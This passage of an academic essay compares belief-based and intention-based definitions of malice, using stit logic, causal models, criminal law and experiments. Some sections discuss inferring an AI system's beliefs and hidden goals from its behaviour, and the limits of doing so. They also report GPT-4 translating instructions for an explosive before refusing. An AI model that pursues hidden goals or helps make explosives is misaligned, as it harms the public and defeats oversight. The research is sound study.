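A court usually tries someone for a particular act, and the theorem cannot settle any single case. At a violation rate of 99%, the operator may have had a belief below 0.9 in up to a tenth of its discharges, and the rate doesn't show which ones. To judge one discharge, the court would need to know what the operator had seen and heard that morning, just as it would need to know Bob's reply to judge Alice.

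Knowing that a violation occurred helps a little. When Alice is certain that Bob will not fire, she is right, so she never has this belief when both fire. Similarly, an agent with accurate beliefs never commits a violation that it was certain would not happen, but it can commit one that it thought unlikely. At a violation rate of 99%, up to 9% of violations could occur when the agent's belief was below 0.9.

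The theorem is therefore better suited to judging a pattern of conduct than a single act. It could support the claim that a company usually expected its discharges to break the permit, but not that it expected this on a particular day, such as 3 May.

### When the agent chooses at random

The independence condition requires that, given the agent's information, whether φ holds does not depend on whether the agent does α. If ℓ stands for that information, the condition is:

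Pr(φ and α | ℓ) = Pr(φ | ℓ) × Pr(α | ℓ)

The condition always holds if the agent's information determines what it does, because Pr(α | ℓ) is then 0 or 1. It can fail if the agent chooses at random. Zamir and Moses give the example of an agent that does one of two actions, α or α′, each with probability 0.5. Let φ be "the agent is not doing α". Before the choice, the agent believes φ to degree 0.5, but φ is false whenever the agent does α.

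A polluter could exploit this with a program that dumps the plant's waste with probability 0.5 and otherwise stores it in a tank that cannot leak. A violation follows every time the program dumps, so someone reading the record might conclude that it was certain a violation would follow. But the program has the same information before each random choice, so its degree of belief that a violation will follow is always 0.5.

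The program shouldn't be cleared on these grounds, since Bᵢ[a]V concerns what it believes dumping would lead to, not whether it expects to dump. An investigator can identify the relevant belief by replacing "a violation will follow" with a fact that was already settled, such as "the tank holds waste". Zamir and Moses prove that the independence condition holds for every fact that depends only on the past, even if the agent then acts at random. So if the tank held waste every time the program dumped it, the program was certain each time that the tank held waste. The method is less useful for the channel, where a violation also depends on what the second operator does afterwards.

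### Agents with false beliefs

A more serious problem is that agents in this model can't be wrong about probabilities. Suppose an operator is mistakenly sure that the filter on the channel always runs. A violation follows 98% of its discharges, so by the theorem the operator's average belief that a violation will follow is 0.98, but its actual belief is 0. The reverse happens with the woman who stirs sugar into her husband's tea, since no harm follows although she is certain that she is killing him.

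The theorem measures how strongly the agent's information supported the belief. That is close to what the agent should have believed, which is the test for negligence. A prosecutor who relied only on the violation rate would convict the deluded operator of malice for what may have been a stupid mistake.

Small errors in the operator's beliefs matter less. If its degree of belief is never more than 0.05 away from the true probability, a violation rate of 99% still implies a belief of at least 0.85 in at least 90% of cases. The investigator therefore needs separate evidence that the agent's beliefs were roughly accurate. Experience can provide some of this evidence, since an operator that found dead fish after each of its first hundred discharges has had ample opportunity to learn that discharges kill fish. Such evidence is not available for a first discharge.

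The model must also include a probability for every uncertain event. Zamir and Moses point out that without a probability for Alice's "go" signal, one could not say how strongly Bob, having received no message, believes that she is firing. Similarly, an investigator who has no idea how often unlabelled tanks hold waste cannot say how strongly an agent believed that one of them did.

### Different models behind the same conduct

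Even an agent with accurate beliefs about what it has experienced may hold very different beliefs about everything else. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far observers can infer an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour and use them to predict what it will do in a new environment. They make three main assumptions:

- The system behaves as if it had a causal model of the world.
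- The system is "grounded": in the environment where observers have watched it, its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision.
- It chooses whatever its model predicts will give the highest expected utility, and observers can measure that utility.

The observers also need data on every decision, so the system must have tried each of them at some point.

Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, called X and Y here. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Types 1 and 4 naturally have a different level of blood pressure from the rest. Suppose some patients start taking a second drug that gives everyone the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. Two models of the disease agree about ordinary patients but disagree about these:

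| Patients | Treatment X works for | Treatment Y works for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | Types 3 and 4 (40%) | Types 1, 2 and 4 (60%) |
| Patients on the second drug, model 1 | Type 4 (20%) | Types 1, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) |
| Patients on the second drug, model 2 | Types 2, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) | Types 1 and 4 (40%) |

Both models fit everything observers have seen, and the recommended treatment for ordinary patients is Y under both. For patients on the second drug, the recommended treatment is still Y under model 1 but X under model 2.

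Suppose the system gives treatment Y to patients on the second drug, and most of them stay ill. If it has model 1, it made an honest mistake. If it has model 2, it believed that X would have helped twice as many. Its choice of Y would be evidence for model 1 if observers could assume that it wants patients to recover, but someone who suspects malice can't assume that.

Watching the system in more environments narrows the range of possible models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know that something has changed but not how, they cannot rule out any decision. Observers also cannot rule out any decision if the system pursues a hidden goal with no known relation to the utility they measure. Smaller departures from the assumptions only loosen the bounds. In the medical example, exact grounding implies that the system thinks Y is at most 0.4 worse than X for patients on the second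 drug, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. If its probabilities may be off by 0.1, the limit rises to 0.55.

### What must a grounded agent believe about harm?

Bellot and colleagues also ask what a grounded system must believe about the harm it does. They define the harm of a choice, relative to some baseline, as the probability that the outcome is bad but would have been good under the baseline. Nobody can observe this directly, because each case has only one outcome. But if p is the probability of a good outcome under the choice and p₀ is the probability under the baseline, the harm must lie within these limits:

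max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p)

The limits come from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013). Bellot and colleagues print a different formula, which seems to be a mistake. Their formula gives limits for the probability that both options turn out well. If both always do, it gives a harm of 1, but the harm is 0 by their own definition.

For the operator that uses the channel instead of storing its waste, p is 0.02 and p₀ is 0.99, so the harm is between 0.97 and 0.98. Whatever model the operator has, if it is grounded, it must believe that it is very probably fouling a river that storage would have kept clean. This holds whatever the operator wants, because the limits follow from grounding alone. The lower limit is also the difference made, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it.

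The limits can be much less informative about a good choice. If the doctor gives treatment C, after which 10% of patients die, instead of treatment A, after which 55% die, the harm of choosing C is between 0 and 0.10. He may believe that C never kills anyone whom A would have saved, or that every patient who dies after C would have lived after A and he is sacrificing these patients to save a larger number of others. Both beliefs are consistent with the death rates. Tian and Pearl show that if the first belief is true, the harm of choosing A instead of C is exactly 0.45, but the two death rates cannot establish whether it is true.

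For some norms, a record of violations can never show that the agent believed it was violating them. Suppose V means that a decision was unfair, in the sense that the person would have fared differently had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour by a grounded system is compatible with its believing that there is no such difference. They do find informative limits for a different test of discrimination, which changes a person's group while holding the other relevant facts fixed.

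*General agents need world models* gives some reason for optimism about inferring an agent's beliefs. In it, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that any agent able to generalise to a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. A policy covers what the agent would do in situations that have never arisen, so it contains far more information than a list of past violations. They also show that better performance, or more complex goals, requires a more accurate model. Delusion is therefore a less plausible explanation for a capable agent's violations. A system that can run a plant through many unfamiliar tasks is unlikely to be badly wrong about where its pipes lead, although it could still be wrong about one filter.

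## Must a malicious agent also want the violation?

Suppose an investigator has established that an agent fully expected a violation and went ahead. The agent is malicious under the belief definition, but under the intention definition the investigator still has to show that the agent acted in order to bring the violation about.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference with two wartime pilots. The terror bomber attacks a town to kill civilians, because he expects their deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The strategic bomber attacks a munitions factory in the same town, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians. Neither pilot enjoys killing. If V means that the pilot has killed civilians, both are malicious under the belief definition, but only the terror bomber is malicious under the intention definition, because only he needs the deaths to achieve his goal.

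The plant operator that dumps its waste to prevent an explosion resembles the strategic bomber. The operator is not malicious under the intention definition, because emptying the tank prevents the explosion and polluting the river contributes nothing to that goal.

However, the intention definition doesn't excuse everyone who has a good cause. Ashton describes the case of Smith (1960), who bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because bribing the mayor was his means of exposing corruption. Similarly, the terror bomber may believe that a quick surrender will save lives.

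### The doctrine of double effect

The moral rule behind the distinction is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, an action with good and bad effects is permissible if the good effects outweigh the bad, the agent intends the good ones, and the agent does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means. The strategic bomber can meet these conditions if the factory is important enough, but the terror bomber intends the bad effect as a means and so can't meet them, however many lives the surrender would save.

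Many people's judgments fit the doctrine. In the trolley problem, most people approve of diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They are less willing to accept the diversion when the side track loops back to the five, so that the trolley stops only if it hits the one person. The death toll is the same in both versions, but in the loop version hitting the one person is the means of saving the five.

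The doctrine gives less support to the intention definition than it seems to. A strategic bomber who destroys a small workshop next to a crowded hospital intends no deaths, but his action is still impermissible under the doctrine because the good of destroying the workshop does not outweigh the deaths. So someone can accept the doctrine and still condemn people for harm they merely foresaw.

### What do the two bombers intend?

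Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn the distinction into a calculation. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been fixed in advance. More exactly, let O be a set of outcome variables. The agent intends to affect them by doing a if some alternative a′ satisfies

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at the values a would have given it)

and no smaller set has this property. EU is expected utility.

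Suppose that victory is worth 100 to each pilot, the civilian deaths are worth −10, and the flight costs 1. Bombing is therefore worth 100 − 10 − 1 = 89 to both of them. Now suppose that the civilians will die even if the pilot stays at home:

- **Terror bomber:** the deaths still make the enemy surrender, so staying at home is worth 100 − 10 = 90. This is better than bombing, so he intended the deaths.
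- **Strategic bomber:** the factory is still standing and there is no victory, so staying at home is worth −10. He would rather bomb, so he did not intend the deaths.

The strategic bomber intended to destroy the factory. If the factory were going to blow up by itself, staying at home would be worth 100 to him.

The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If he gains only from Rufus's death, he does not intend to kill Sibella. But if he gains 50 from each death, he would still plant the bomb if one of them were going to die anyway. He would have no reason to plant it only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

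Under the same rule, a strategic bomber who hates the civilians can intend their deaths as well as the destruction of the factory. If their deaths are worth +10 to him instead of −10, bombing is worth 109 and staying at home while the factory blows up is worth only 100, so he intends the deaths. Oddly, this result depends on the price of fuel. If the deaths were worth only +0.5 to him, bombing would be worth 99.5, so he would stay at home if the factory were going to blow up anyway. The deaths would then be unintended, though he would still welcome them.

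The definition also does not count extreme indifference as intent. Suppose the strategic bomber could instead destroy an equally useful factory in the desert, where nobody lives, but flying there would use fuel worth 20. The desert option is worth 80 to him and bombing the town is worth 89, so he bombs the town. He has killed civilians to save fuel, but under the definition he did not intend their deaths, because the desert option would have been no more attractive if those deaths were going to happen whatever he did.

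### How finely must a means be described?

The terror bomber can reply that he does not intend the civilians' deaths, which raises what philosophers call the closeness problem. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, and would be delighted if they then turned out to be alive. Philippa Foot had earlier raised the same difficulty with a group of people trapped in a cave by a man stuck in its mouth. If they blow him up with dynamite, they can hardly claim that they only wanted him out of the way and merely foresaw his death.

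The formal definition does not solve this problem. In the trolley loop, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, and intends to kill him if there is a single variable for his death. They think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the model.

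The terror bomber can use the same trick. Suppose one variable represents whether the bombs hit the civilians, another represents whether the civilians die, and the enemy surrenders on seeing the hits. If the hits are fixed in advance, he doesn't need to fly, but if only the deaths are fixed, say because of an epidemic, the enemy fights on and he still has to. So he counts as having intended to hit the civilians and having killed them as a side effect.

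Principles about means and ends do not settle whether a terror bomber must intend the deaths he causes. Ashton holds that an agent that directly intends a final result also directly intends any intermediate results that it must bring about first. Applying this principle still requires deciding whether the deaths are necessary or just the hits. John Broome's version, quoted in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, is weaker. It requires a rational agent to intend a means only if the agent believes that the means would not occur unless the agent intended it. A terror bomber who would drop the same bombs while intending only to "hit" people can say that the deaths would occur anyway, so Broome's version does not require him to intend them.

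Whoever writes the norm can avoid some of this by forbidding attacks on civilians as well as killing them. Hitting civilians is then itself a violation, and the terror bomber needs to hit them however the plan is described.

Taken literally, the intention definition applies only to people who want to break a rule as such, or who need it to be broken, like a rebel who breaks a curfew to defy the government. It leaves out the terror bomber, who needs dead civilians but would be just as satisfied if killing them were legal. If we add "the norm has been broken" to the model as a consequence of the deaths, the calculation shows that he does not intend it. To include him, the definition needs a belief condition too, requiring that the agent intended an outcome and knew that this outcome was a violation.

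### Intention in criminal law

Ashton's account of direct intent gives the expected result for the bombers. The terror bomber directly intends the deaths because they are his means to an end, while the strategic bomber has only oblique intent because, for him, the deaths are a side effect.

An agent can directly intend a result without liking it. A terror bomber who regrets his victims' deaths, for example, still intends to kill them. In *Mohan* (1976), as Ashton reports, the Court of Appeal defined intent as a decision to bring about a result "no matter whether the accused desired that consequence of his act or not". So "wanting" a violation has to mean aiming at it.

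In England, the Law Commission's draft criminal code of 1989 combined both definitions. It would have made a result intentional if the person acted in order to bring it about or was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Under this wording, both bombers kill intentionally.

That would also cover some people who face a terrible choice. The legal scholar J. C. Smith gave the example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but that the fire would kill the child. Smith proposed that people should not be treated as obliquely intending a result that it is their purpose to avoid. This exception excuses the father, who is trying to protect his child from serious harm. It doesn't clearly excuse the operator that dumps its waste to prevent an explosion, because the operator's purpose is to avoid deaths, not pollution.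 The exception might apply if the explosion would have polluted the river anyway.

### Testing machines for intentions

Researchers can sometimes fix an outcome in advance and watch what a computer program does, which a court can't do with a defendant. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for this purpose. An agent that chooses one action over another intends to cause an outcome if the other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he still would if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

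This definition gives the same verdicts on the bombers as the earlier one, but it corrects a fault. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define what it is to intend a particular value of a variable, and the intended value is the best one that the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues offer the counterexample of a recommendation program that earns a reward while a user watches. The best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which the program can't influence. Under the older definition, the program intends that outcome and not the watching that it causes. Similarly, if the terror bomber thought a dam might burst by itself and kill so many people that the enemy surrendered at once, he would intend the death toll from the flood and not the one from his bombing.

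Ward and colleagues therefore define intention separately for each possible setting. They prove that an agent can intend to cause only what it believes its decision causes, and can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. The second result is awkward for a definition of malice, because it makes it easier to show that a strategic bomber doesn't intend civilian deaths if he cares nothing about civilians than if he hates killing them. If he is indifferent, no path runs from the deaths to his utility, so a causal diagram is enough to show that he doesn't intend them. If he hates killing, there is such a path, and showing the same thing takes a calculation.

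Their behavioural test does not require knowing the agent's utility. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They first applied the test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once a coin was in front of it, so getting the coin had been its goal.

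They then tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised him to chew the aspirin. According to the test, this change showed that it had intended to get him medical help. In another trial, they told the model to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but not when the user said "apple". When they added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it aimed for "monkey" first, which suggests that it also intended the means to its goal.

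In a third trial, which is more relevant to malice, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. By the test, it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or it may have recognised them all along and given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new wording. The explanations differ under the belief definition, because in the first the model did not know it was translating instructions for an explosive.

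These trials were demonstrations with a few prompts. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the agent adapts reliably and the observer shares its causal model. Richens and colleagues' proof that capable agents must have learned a model of their environment makes the first assumption more plausible for newer systems, but it doesn't help when the observer describes the situation differently from the agent.

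### Intention operators in stit logic

Broersen's follow-up, *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action*, adds purpose, which his first logic lacked. In the new logic, an agent can knowingly bring about a side effect without doing so intentionally, so the logic distinguishes between the bombers.

Ramírez Abarca also has an intention operator, I. An agent is motivationally responsible for φ if it sees to φ both knowingly and intentionally, and could knowingly have prevented it:

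Kₐ[a]φ ∧ Iₐ[a]φ ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬φ

The terror bomber fits this formula if staying at home would have kept the civilians safe. But the strategic bomber may fit it too. Let F mean that the factory is destroyed and D that the civilians die. The following argument uses Ramírez Abarca's axioms, though he doesn't apply them to such a case:

1. The strategic bomber intends to destroy the factory: Iₐ[a]F.
2. Whatever he chooses, he knows that he can't destroy it without killing the civilians: □Kₐ([a]F → [a]D).
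3. One axiom makes an agent intend whatever it knows in this way, so Iₐ([a]F → [a]D).
4. Intentions in this logic are closed under implication, so Iₐ[a]D. He intends to kill the civilians.

If he thinks they have a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, the second step fails and he need not intend their deaths. Whether the two bombers are alike therefore depends on a tiny doubt, just as whether an operator was malicious depended on one under a definition that required certainty.

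Researchers call this the side-effect problem, and their standard example is a man who goes to the dentist believing that a filling will hurt. He intends to have his tooth filled but would deny that he intends to be in pain. *A Stit Logic of Intentionality* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2023) defends the stronger logic by questioning whether he can intend the filling without intending the pain if pain follows in every situation he considers possible. It seems that he can, because he would be pleased if the dentist had an anaesthetic, and pain without a filling would be no use to him.

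*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a logic has the side-effect problem if it makes an agent intend whatever follows logically from an intended result, or even whatever is logically equivalent to one. By this standard, Ramírez Abarca's logic has the problem. However, a logic that drops all such rules can record that the strategic bomber does not intend the deaths, but it does not explain why.

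### Manipulation needs an intention

Leturc and Bonnet designed an operator that leaves out side effects. In their example, which resembles the insurance bomber, a driver deliberately crashes his car to claim on his insurance, and somebody dies in the accident. Under an ordinary deliberate stit operator, the driver deliberately sees to the death, since he caused it and could have avoided it. Leturc and Bonnet write Eᵢφ when agent i's actions lead to φ, and Eᵈᵢφ when i brings about φ deliberately. Their model lists the deliberate effects for each situation, and the driver's list includes the crash but not the death.

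Deliberate effects obey only a few rules. They always occur, the agent always knows which they are, and an agent that deliberately brings about two things deliberately brings about both together. But an agent can deliberately bring about two things together without deliberately bringing about each one. On this account, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and the hazelnuts separately. This is a problem in cases such as terror bombing, because a bomber whose list of deliberate effects contained only "the civilians die and the enemy surrenders" would not deliberately kill anyone. The operator for deliberate effects also treats logically equivalent results alike, so it would not be free of side effects by the standard of *Hyperintensional Intention*.

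Still, it allows them to define a specific wrong. An agent i manipulates an agent j into φ if i deliberately gets j to bring about φ and deliberately conceals this. In the simplest version:

Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ ψ)

The extra part, ψ, stands for anything else that i deliberately brings about at the same time. The definition includes it because deliberate effects can't be split up. Suppose a plant manager tells a driver that some barrels of waste contain water, so that he will empty them into the river. The manager deliberately gets the driver to pollute the river and makes sure that the driver doesn't know it. If the manager had instead threatened to sack the driver unless he emptied the barrels, the driver would have known what was happening. Leturc and Bonnet call this coercion, and its formula has Kⱼ where the formula for the first case has ¬Kⱼ.

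A belief definition does not work for manipulation. If the manager gives a vague order and foresees that the driver will misunderstand it and pollute the river, the manager is malicious under that definition but has not manipulated anyone. Lying also requires an intention under the most common definition, which Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) describe in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*. A liar makes a statement to somebody, believes that it is false and intends the hearer to believe it. Without the intention, every actor who spoke a false line on stage would be lying. Intention is part of what norms against manipulation and lying forbid, but this doesn't show that it is part of malice in general, because polluting a river or killing a civilian requires no particular aim.

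### Do people think foreseen harm is intentional?

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the story half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. In the other story, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent. Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he helped it intentionally.

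A second experiment, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire to capture a hill, gave a similar result. Later studies have confirmed the effect. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a replication project, repeated the chairman experiment with roughly 8,000 people in many countries and found a larger difference than Knobe had.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this result means, although it seems to strongly support the belief definition, since the chairman foresees the harm and does not aim at it. Knobe concluded that moral judgments influence whether people consider an action intentional. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that people say "intentionally" to express blame, because denying it would sound like an excuse. Edouard Machery thought that people see the harm as a cost that the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that people regard costs as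 intentional even when morality is not involved. In his study, most people said that a man who bought a drink for a dollar more than usual paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said that he intentionally got the free souvenir cup that came with it.

Richard Holton's explanation fits malice best. He argues that knowingly violating a norm is enough to violate it intentionally, whereas a person complies with a norm intentionally only if guided by it. This would explain why the indifferent chairman harms the environment intentionally but does not help it intentionally. It also fits another of Knobe's experiments, in which a businessman in Nazi Germany knows that a change to his business will violate a racial law but cares only about profit. Most participants said that he violated the law intentionally, although they presumably thought that violating it was good.

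Other evidence suggests that people do separate knowledge from intention. In a follow-up by Knobe, most people again said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but fewer than a third said that harming it was his intention. In *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?*, Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) let participants choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did. Few said that he harmed the environment intentionally, and most preferred to say that he harmed it knowingly. People answering the original question could condemn a knowing violation only by calling it intentional.

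The experiments therefore show that people blame an agent for harm it foresees and disregards, even without finding a hostile aim. The experiments don't show that people would call the chairman malicious. He says he doesn't care, so the results are weak evidence about agents that regret the harm they foresee and cause.

### Players who gain from others' losses

Game theorists often define malice by preference. A malicious or spiteful player is one whose utility rises when others lose. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, give such a player the utility

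(1 − α) × own profit − α × others' profit

where α measures spite. At 0 the player is merely selfish, and at 1 it cares only about hurting the others.

Suppose two plants bid for the only storage tank in the area. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. The tank is worth $50,000 to the first plant and $30,000 to the second, which knows both figures. If the second plant bids $30,000, its rival wins and makes $20,000. If it bids $45,000, its rival still wins but makes only $5,000. The second plant earns nothing either way, but with α = 0.5 its utility rises from −10,000 to −2,500, so it makes the higher bid purely to hurt its rival.

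Bidding high breaks no rule, so V is false and the plant knows it. The plant could harm its neighbours every day by legal means without being malicious under the belief definition. It would not be malicious under the intention definition either, if the intended harm has to be a violation. A spiteful player may also fail to meet the belief definition because it rarely expects to succeed, like the assassin who fires from far away. However, the operator that dumps its waste to save money is malicious under the belief definition, although it gains nothing from anyone else's loss.

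Malicious players do not always make things worse. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the "price of malice", which measures how much worse a group of selfish players does when some of its members are malicious. In the paper's example, the owners of connected computers decide whether to pay for protection against a virus, and the malicious owners falsely claim to be protected. The virus spreads further if the other owners don't know about the malicious ones. But if they know and are cautious enough, more of them buy protection, and the network can end up better off. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2007) found a similar "windfall of malice" in games where players choose routes through a congested network.

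Preference is therefore a poor test of whether an agent has done wrong. It is a better test of which agents to worry about, because a player with a large α will look for new ways to do harm whenever the rules change.

### Is belief enough?

The best argument for the belief definition is the case of the strategic bomber who kills civilians to save fuel. He foresees their deaths and could easily avoid them, but doesn't. If he isn't malicious because he had no use for the deaths, then almost no polluter is malicious either, since few of them want a dirty river. Requiring an aim would excuse agents who are indifferent to harm and agents who describe their plans narrowly, like the terror bomber who says he only meant to hit people. A belief definition doesn't allow that excuse, because he foresees the deaths however he describes his means.

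The best argument for requiring that a malicious agent want the violation is that aims affect what agents do next. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, points out that an intention makes an agent solve problems and adjust its plans. If the civilians leave the town before the raid, the terror bomber has to find out where they went, while the strategic bomber flies as planned and is relieved. Similarly, an operator that pollutes to save money will stop when storage becomes cheaper, but one that wants to ruin a fishery downstream will look for another way to do it. The belief definition puts all these agents in the same group as an operator that dumps its waste to save its workers from an explosion.

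A defender of the belief definition can add an exception for justified violations, as criminal law does. This would excuse the operator that prevents an explosion, but it wouldn't distinguish hostility from indifference. The intention definition has a similar gap, since it counts both a sadist and a terror bomber who hates what he is doing as malicious, and excuses both reluctant and callous strategic bombers.

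Those last two differ in how much each would give up to avoid the deaths. Bombing the town instead of the desert saves 19 in fuel. A pilot who values the deaths at −10 bombs the town, and one who values them at −50 flies to the desert. If there were no factory in the desert, both would bomb the town with the same beliefs and intentions, so they would be classified the same way under either definition.
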